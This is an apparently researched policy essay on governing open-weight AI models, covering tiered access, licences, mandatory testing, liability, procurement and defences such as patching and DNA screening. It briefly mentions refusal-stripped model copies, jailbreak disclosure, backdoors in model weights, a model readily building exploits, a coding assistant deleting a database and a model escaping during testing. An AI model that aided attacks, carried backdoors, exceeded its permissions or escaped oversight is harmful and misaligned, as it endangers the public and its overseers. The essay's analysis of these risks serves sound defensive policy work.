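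Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced tools as much as the large organisations that Anthropic admits to its programme. Axios reported that the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." Z.ai started a programme, Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to a GLM model for defensive work.

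Maintainers could use that programme without the weights, since their code is already public and Z.ai can run the model for them. The argument is stronger for organisations that can't send their data to an outside company, such as Hugging Face after the July break-in or a bank with an isolated network. They might need the weights, but not necessarily on the day criminals get them. Z.ai could have given vetted defenders private copies several months before publishing the weights, though every extra copy would have made a leak more likely.

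Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saw the launch very differently, warning on 17 August that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, but his warning and Z.ai's argument can both be right, because a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang would download the same model.

### Tiers of access

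Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work at the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper *Beyond the Binary* makes the fullest case for matching access to risk. It describes four arrangements:

- Anyone can download the weights. They think this would remain appropriate for most models.
- Only credentialed researchers can download them. This would suit a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way, with approved users who agree to security rules.
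- Researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that never gives them the weights.
- The developer withholds the model. They accept that this could leave most of the world without access to some of the best models.

The paper sets no numerical thresholds, so a developer couldn't use it to assign a particular model to a tier. It calls for government AI safety institutes to work out the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. One tool it suggests is the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer explains why a release is safe and gives evidence for each step.

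Under their general criterion, a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. The July letter would instead tie protections to demonstrated harm. When the evidence is poor, as it usually is for biology, the tiered approach would keep a model closed, while the letter's approach would allow its release. A reasonable compromise is to ask for more evidence as the worst plausible harm increases, so that a modest translation model doesn't need a safety case.

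The restricted tiers have practical problems too. A downloaded copy can leak, so a developer should offer credentialed downloads only if it could tolerate a leak. A sandbox is effectively a closed model with unusually good access for researchers. It is safer than a download, but researchers can do less with it, especially if they want to retrain the model.

### How developers behave now

*Beyond the Binary* reviews developers' safety practices using a handful of examples from 2024 and 2025 rather than a systematic survey. Some companies had thorough testing procedures and others had almost none. Mistral had published a system for moderating users' inputs but no tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta had a safety framework but released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against it.

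The paper also contrasts two companies' releases. Anthropic put extra protections on its closed Claude Opus 4 because the model might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index. The contrast shows that companies follow different rules, but it doesn't show that R1 was as dangerous as Claude Opus 4, because a general score is weak evidence of whether a model can help with weapons.

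These examples are too few and too old to show how common careful testing is today. Z.ai's delay and its later framework with Concordia suggest some improvement. But Z.ai did not publish the results of the evaluation it said it had done, so in one respect it gave outsiders less to judge than OpenAI had a year earlier.

### Licences that restrict use

A developer can also forbid certain uses in the licence. Meta's Llama licence banned military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used a Llama model to develop a model for military use. *Beyond the Binary* cites this as evidence that licences offer little practical security once weights are public. One violation doesn't show that licences have no effect, but it suggests they may not restrain people whom the developer can't sue, and they won't deter someone already willing to commit a serious crime.

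Licences have more influence over companies with lawyers and reputations to protect. GLM-5.3's licence closely follows the MIT text but adds a condition for companies that host models for others. Hosts whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. This condition makes the full model's licence unlikely to qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, although Flash's MIT licence should.

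As a safety measure, the condition targets the wrong companies. Large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon already have security teams that can watch for misuse, while a small host with no monitoring needs no review. noze notes that the licence also exempts companies that only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Such a reseller probably supplied the DeepSeek model used against South Korea's banks.

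It is hard to tell whether the condition changed anyone's behaviour. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The looser licence might account for some of the difference, but Flash is also less than half the size and much easier to run.

### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face lets developers require users to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading a model. This gives the developer a list of users, but anyone on the list can upload a copy elsewhere. The site also hosts copies of models with their refusals removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss within months of its release, according to Özcan and colleagues.

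Sites that host models do screen for some dangers. Guardian, a tool from the security company Protect AI, checks models on Hugging Face for backdoors and other threats, and has found vulnerabilities in thousands of them. This screening protects people who download a model, but not anyone they might use it to attack.

A stricter policy at one site can move the problem to another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the popular image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Users then copied about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban may still have reduced the number of fake intimate images, because some people probably gave up looking for the models, but a rule shared by several large sites would have worked better.

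### Reporting flaws in published models

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. With an open model, publishing a new jailbreak gives attackers a technique that will work on existing copies indefinitely, but keeping it secret leaves companies that host the model unable to defend against it. Researchers could tell the main hosts first, since a host can block the technique on its own servers even if nobody fixes the weights.

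Reports can also influence the next model, though recent evidence is discouraging. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 readily built exploits. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but Irregular still saw no refusals. Z.ai may have disagreed with CAISI about which tasks a model should refuse, or tried and failed to fix the problem. By contrast, Anthropic took only weeks to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5, though a government order was keeping the model offline at the time.

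## How governments can encourage responsible open development

Precautions such as testing and early access cost a developer money but mostly benefit other people. Governments can require these precautions, make them cheaper or more profitable, or protect people from whatever models are released. None of these options involves banning open-weight models, though a badly designed testing rule can have the same effect as a ban.

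An invented case shows how much each policy would change. A 40-person American laboratory plans to spend $30 million training a coding model, publish the weights and earn its money from hosting. It could take three precautions:

- Filter dangerous biology and published exploits out of the training data, for $300,000.
- Have experts test the model with its refusals removed, for $2 million.
- Give security teams early access and publish three months later, losing $3 million in sales.

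The laboratory's customers want good code and won't pay extra for any of this, so the laboratory will skip all three unless something changes. Meanwhile, a Chinese competitor with no American property or government contracts is training a similar model.

### Testing every capable model

Dario Amodei and MacCarthy both want mandatory tests for capable models, whether open or closed. The most detailed bill on outside checks is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Congress has been slow, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

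#### What triggers a test

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. It requires continuing outside assessments of whether safety measures are adequate only for the largest developers, defined as companies that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The laboratory's model would take roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act wouldn't apply to it. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

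A trigger based on capability would work better, with the full test required only for models that score highly on a cheap screening test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thinks such a threshold is also easier to justify in law than a rule aimed at openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm. It adds that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold by themselves.

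The Act closes one gap in the White House's voluntary framework. If a company sells a model as a closed service and later releases the weights, the Act treats the release as a substantial modification and requires the company to publish a new report on the model's risks.

#### Who tests

*Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), compares two possible testers of AI models. One is CAISI, which already tests models and could easily use classified information. But its budget is only $15 million, and a president could pressure it to favour some companies over others. The alternative is private verifiers with a government licence, which the FRONTIER Act would use. They might work faster and with less political interference, but the companies they check would also pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage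 securities before 2008.

The Act tries to prevent this with independence rules and the threat of losing the licence. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would face few other penalties. Verifiers would report on a company's safety practices at least every six months, but they wouldn't pass or fail each model before release. Sexton complains that nobody would have to decide whether a model should reach the public.

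Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes other candidates, including a neutral international agency and a government-supervised industry body, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed. The international agency would be the hardest to create, but it's the only one of these that might get Chinese developers to test their models before publishing them anywhere.

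#### What happens when a model fails

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Catastrophic means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release for up to 45 days, and renew the suspension for 90 days at a time with a new finding for each renewal. The company could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. In the order, the Secretary would have to explain the danger and what, if anything, would fix it. This process is much fairer than the one used in June, when a letter took Fable 5 offline.

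For an open model, however, an order is useful mainly before publication. It would cover fine-tuned copies but bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. Because the Act doesn't require a verdict before each release, an order might easily come after the model is published.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would block a release only rarely. In *Responsibility follows control*, he asks for clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he hadn't seen public evidence that any open model was that dangerous. This is a good test for hacking, but in biology the first attack could be the worst, so a government would have to act on less evidence.

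#### When a test becomes a ban

A testing rule becomes a ban if open developers have no way to pass. This would happen if passing required them to monitor users or recall copies. It could also happen because open developers have fewer ways to fix a failure. A closed developer that fails can add a classifier on its servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and try again within weeks. An open developer has to change the weights, and no known method removes a model's hacking ability without damaging its ability to program. A coding model that failed because of its hacking ability might never be released. A government could defend that result if the model was far more dangerous than anything already public, but not if it was only slightly more dangerous than GLM-5.3.

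Testing queues are another danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal in which CAISI must test models before release but can't block them, and developers can go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The institute points out that such a rule works only as well as CAISI's capacity allows. But if developers had to wait for a result with no deadline, a shortage of testers would delay the release of harmless models. At $2 million a test, CAISI's whole budget would pay for seven tests a year. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years, enough for 50 tests a year if it spent the money on nothing else.

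If the government adopts a capability trigger and pays for the full test, the laboratory must test its model and also has a reason to filter its training data months beforehand. If the model fails, the laboratory could have to train it again for $30 million. Filtering costs $300,000, and if it makes failure five percentage points less likely, it saves an average of $1.5 million.

The Chinese competitor can ignore the rule unless it wants American customers. Just Security proposes letting Chinese models onto the American market only if they pass the same tests as American ones, and notes that China already screens AI services for forbidden content before the public can use them. The proposal would give the competitor a reason to test its model if it hoped to sell through American cloud companies, but it could still publish the weights from Beijing without testing.

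### Liability for what each party controls

Buytaert would divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. Developers control training, testing and release. Hosting sites control which files they check, and companies that build products control what the model can do without a person's approval. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's database, the company that gave it permission to do so should be held responsible. If a criminal removes a model's refusals and uses it to attack a hospital, the criminal is responsible for the attack, and the developer should be held responsible only for careless testing or release.

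European product law already divides responsibility in a similar way for ordinary open-source software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product and a flaw in the software injures someone, the company is liable rather than the volunteers who wrote it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the open-source components they use, report flaws to the components' maintainers and share any fixes.

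The first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act alarmed open-source groups, which feared that it would treat volunteers like manufacturers. Lawmakers then created a category called "stewards", mainly for foundations that support open-source projects, with light duties and no fines. This category is a useful precedent for universities and non-profits that publish weights. It fits Meta and Z.ai less well, because they publish weights as part of a business. Product law also deals mostly with defects, and a model that writes a working exploit for a criminal has no defect in the ordinary sense.

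American law is less settled. Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent on whether publishing a model that later enables a large attack is negligent. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that this uncertainty hurts open developers most, because they cannot control later uses and nobody has told them what reasonable care means.

A legal safe harbour would reduce the uncertainty by protecting developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of a model, provided they had filtered, tested and documented it to a published standard. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a similar defence against certain data-breach claims if they follow a recognised security standard. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers but not the developers who pass their reviews, so it gives developers less reason to do well in those reviews.

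Liability works poorly on small companies like the laboratory because they can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose the laboratory is worth $50 million and has a 2% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit. Avoiding that risk is worth only 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, to the laboratory. Filtering and testing would cost $2.3 million, so it does neither. A large company that could pay the full damages would value avoiding the same risk at $10 million, and would take all three precautions if the standard required them. If the government paid for the test, the laboratory would only have to spend $300,000 on filtering, so it would accept the deal. Compulsory insurance could also help, but insurers have little experience to base prices on.

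Victims who sued a model's developer would struggle to prove that its model caused their loss. The hacker who broke into South Korea's banks, for example, used models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI, so the banks' customers would find it hard to show which one was responsible. A Chinese developer could also ignore an American judgment.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust exemption for companies that regularly release capable open-weight models, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading closed developers want such an exemption so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The proposal would therefore influence the companies best able to pay for careful testing. But they might release only models too weak to compete with their own products, and regulators would have to make sure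 that cooperation on security didn't become cooperation on prices.

### Government purchasing and technical standards

The Atlantic Council points out that a government can refuse to buy a model without banning others from using it. Governments can also use contracts to reward careful developers. Hedlin wants agencies to prefer secure, high-performing American open models over closed ones when they need to customise models or run them on their own machines. Some agencies already buy from open developers. Reflection AI will supply models to the US national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

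Suppose an agency offers the laboratory a contract worth $4 million in profit if it filters and tests. The two precautions cost $2.3 million, so the laboratory accepts. If the agency also required the three-month delay, the total cost would be $5.3 million and the laboratory would decline, unless the government ran the test for free. The Chinese competitor would notice only the delay. If it published its own model one month into the delay, the laboratory might lose more than $3 million in sales, and defenders would get only one month's head start.

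Government purchasing rules can easily fail to reward responsible development. A preference for American models does nothing for safety if it has no safety conditions. Agencies also care mostly about their own security, such as whether an email can hijack their AI assistant. Misuse of the public weights by strangers makes little difference to an agency, so officials would have to deliberately add requirements to the contract to address it.

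Government testing can help buyers even when a developer doesn't cooperate. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that in CAISI's tests, one of DeepSeek's models never refused to help with a cyberattack or an online fraud, while similar American models almost always refused. But an agency shouldn't put too much weight on refusals by a model that anyone can modify.

Standards for model files are cheaper and less controversial. By April 2025, Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, War on the Rocks reports. Files in some older formats can run hidden code as soon as someone loads a model, while newer formats, such as safetensors, hold only the model's numbers and a description of them. Agencies could accept only models that use the safer formats and carry the publisher's digital signature. A small developer could meet both requirements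 in an afternoon.

A signature shows who published a file but not whether to trust them. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer and had signed the releases as a legitimate co-maintainer. A developer could likewise sign a model with a backdoor trained into its weights, and a file scanner wouldn't find the backdoor.

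Standards for dangerous capabilities will take longer. *Beyond the Binary* argues that formal international bodies are too slow and recommends that government AI safety institutes publish risk thresholds and testing methods in the meantime. The safe harbour and the contract conditions would both need these so that developers know what standard they have to meet.

### Public computing, data and evaluation tools

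The Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August to produce open-weight models for science. Its first partner is Arcee, a small American developer. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company found its own computing power and does the training, while the government provides data and scientific problems. Other developers may need government help with computing power more than with data.

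The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to keep one version of a model for years and run it on their own systems. It also warns that open-weight models still need permissions, activity logs and isolated test environments. According to the department's *Models Team Fact Sheet*, its researchers are building open tools to test models for safety and scientific validity. Shared tools would save small developers from writing their own and let outsiders repeat the tests.

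Governments can encourage safety earlier by providing computing time than by buying models. A developer needs chips before it trains a model, when it can still filter the training data, but it usually sells the model after training. If the government offered the laboratory $10 million of computing time on condition that it take all three precautions, the laboratory would accept, because the precautions cost only $5.3 million.

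Switzerland has shown that a public project can produce a thoroughly open model. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with its weights, code and a full account of its training data. But it was well behind the frontier, so it provides little evidence about whether public money can produce a model that is both safe and competitive.

Hedlin suggests a much bigger programme called an advance market commitment. The government would set performance and safety criteria and pay any American developer whose open-weight model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments and a foundation made a similar $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Manufacturers supplied the vaccines to poorer countries, though some critics think they would have done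 so for less.

A safe model is harder to specify than a vaccine. If the government judged safety only by how often a model refuses harmful requests, it could spend billions on a powerful model that people could quickly turn into a hacking tool. It would need to test what the model can do after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards. Even then, the programme would speed up the development of capable open models, so it makes more sense for a government that mainly fears dependence on China than for one that mainly fears misuse.

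Public support would not change the Chinese competitor's choices. It might draw away some of its law-abiding customers, but criminals would still pick whichever model was most useful.

### Research on safeguards that survive release

Companies have little reason to pay for this research. An open developer can't charge for a safeguard that its competitors can copy, and a closed developer can rely on monitoring. Public money has already helped. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the study with the best evidence for filtering training data.

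The most useful next experiment would be to train a model of realistic size on filtered data, because much of the case for responsible open development depends on the result. DeepSeek priced the chip-hours that trained V3 at about $5.6 million. Training two models of that size, one on filtered data and one on ordinary data, would therefore cost around $11 million in computing. Salaries and failed runs would add to this, but the computing would cost less than CAISI's current annual budget.

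Governments should also pay independent researchers to try to break government-funded safeguards. Several published safeguards looked durable until outside researchers tested them. Funders could withhold part of each grant until an outside team has tried to remove the safeguard.

This research would make precautions cheaper, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to take them. If someone published a ready-made filter that cut the laboratory's filtering cost from $300,000 to $50,000, the laboratory would still need a reason to use it, such as a contract, a test or its own conscience. However, the Chinese competitor could use the filter too. Hedlin compares sharing such methods to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Chinese developers have their own reasons to want these methods, since criminals can attack Chinese companies as well.

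The research might fail, especially for hacking, which may be inseparable from programming.

### Defences that work against any model

If hospitals patched their computers, both the laboratory's and its competitor's models would do less damage, even though neither company would change its plans as a result. These defences also help against closed models, stolen weights and human attackers. Mishcon de Reya compares the approach with cryptography, where engineers assume the attacker knows the method and design a system that is secure anyway.

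#### Faster patching

Much of the world's software relies on free components whose maintainers have little time or money. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic but received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that had used it for free then paid for full-time developers.

AI could overwhelm open-source maintainers with reports of flaws unless they also get help fixing them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft, includes a section on supporting maintainers of critical open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give them grants for patching and maintenance and require AI companies to provide access to models that can find and fix flaws.

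A contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, provided good evidence that AI can do this work. In the final, in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and fixed 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Real projects are messier, and a maintainer still has to check each fix.

Funding maintainers solves only part of the problem. In the earlier example, defenders found 60% of flaws, vendors fixed half of those, and users installed half of the fixes, which together closed 15% of the flaws. If grants raised the share fixed to 90%, defenders would close 27%. If users also installed 90% of the fixes, they would close 49%. Governments therefore also have to pay for measures that get fixes installed, such as automatic updates and replacing old hospital equipment.

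Governments could also prepare for new AI abilities before open models have them, much as Drupal's security team prepares a fix before it announces a flaw. In 2024 NTIA recommended audits of the most capable closed models, because what those models can do now is a guide to what open models will probably do later. Such audits would require nothing of open developers. If one found that a closed model had become good at attacking hospital software, hospitals might have four to seven months to prepare before an open model caught up.

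#### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs synthetic DNA. Many of the companies that sell it check both the order and the customer, but American law has long left these checks largely up to the companies, so an attacker can look for a careless seller.

In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Legally requiring suppliers to screen orders, and checking them regularly with test orders like these, would cost little compared with a pandemic. The cost would fall on suppliers rather than AI developers.

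DNA screening software has to improve along with AI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that existing software often missed the DNA that encodes them. After the software's makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the most worrying designs. Screening can't stop someone who already has a dangerous sample or owns a machine that makes DNA.

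### Careless developers and unequal burdens

Critics of voluntary policies point out that the least careful developers can ignore them. A criminal needs only one dangerous model, so one careless release can enable harm even if every other release is careful. Grants and contracts mostly attract developers who were already fairly careful. Axios quotes policy adviser Joseph Hoefer making a similar complaint about the White House's voluntary framework, which he thinks was never suited to Kimi K3 or Qwen.

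This is right, and it is the best reason to make testing mandatory for the most capable models. But American testing rules, liability and even a ban on publication wouldn't bind a careless developer in Beijing either. Governments' realistic options for dealing with that developer are an agreement with China, conditions on its access to foreign customers, and defences that work whatever it does. Incentives still have some value, because they reduce the number of careless releases and so the chance that one of them is the most dangerous model available.

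Supporters of open models object that mandatory testing burdens open developers more than closed ones. Open developers often have less money, and AI Frontiers argues that closed developers can more easily comply with rules that assume developers control their models. Governments can deal with the cost fairly easily by screening models cheaply, fully testing only those that score highly, and paying for the tests with public money. Regulators can also judge a model before release without requiring the developer to control it afterwards. AI Frontiers itself accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release, along with a documented decision that considers the foreseeable risks.

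Part of the burden would remain. Open models will fail more often because they have to pass without the monitoring and classifiers that a closed model can rely on. This gap reflects a real difference in risk, but it would become unfair if regulators ignored the ways closed models fail, such as theft of the weights or an escape during testing, or if they failed an open model for abilities that people could already download elsewhere.

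| Policy | Whose behaviour it can change | Cost to small developers | Evidence that it would reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Domestic developers; foreign ones that want local customers | Low if the public pays and screening comes first; otherwise high | Good that tests find dangerous abilities; little on whether a legal duty prevents harm |
| Liability with a safe harbour | Large domestic companies; small ones much less | Uncertain without a clear standard; moderate with one | Weak, with no precedent for open weights |
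| Purchasing conditions | Developers that want government contracts | None unless they bid | Weak for safety |
| File standards | Developers and hosting sites | Very low | Good against malicious files; poor against backdoors in weights |
| Public computing, data and test tools | Developers that accept the conditions | Negative, since they receive help | Good that it produces open models; weak that it makes them safer |
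| Safeguard research | Any developer that chooses to use the results | Very low | Good for biology in small models; weak for hacking |
| Faster patching | Software makers and users, whichever model attackers use | None | Strong where people install the fixes |
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers, whichever model attackers use | None | Moderate; it catches known threats, but tests have found large gaps |
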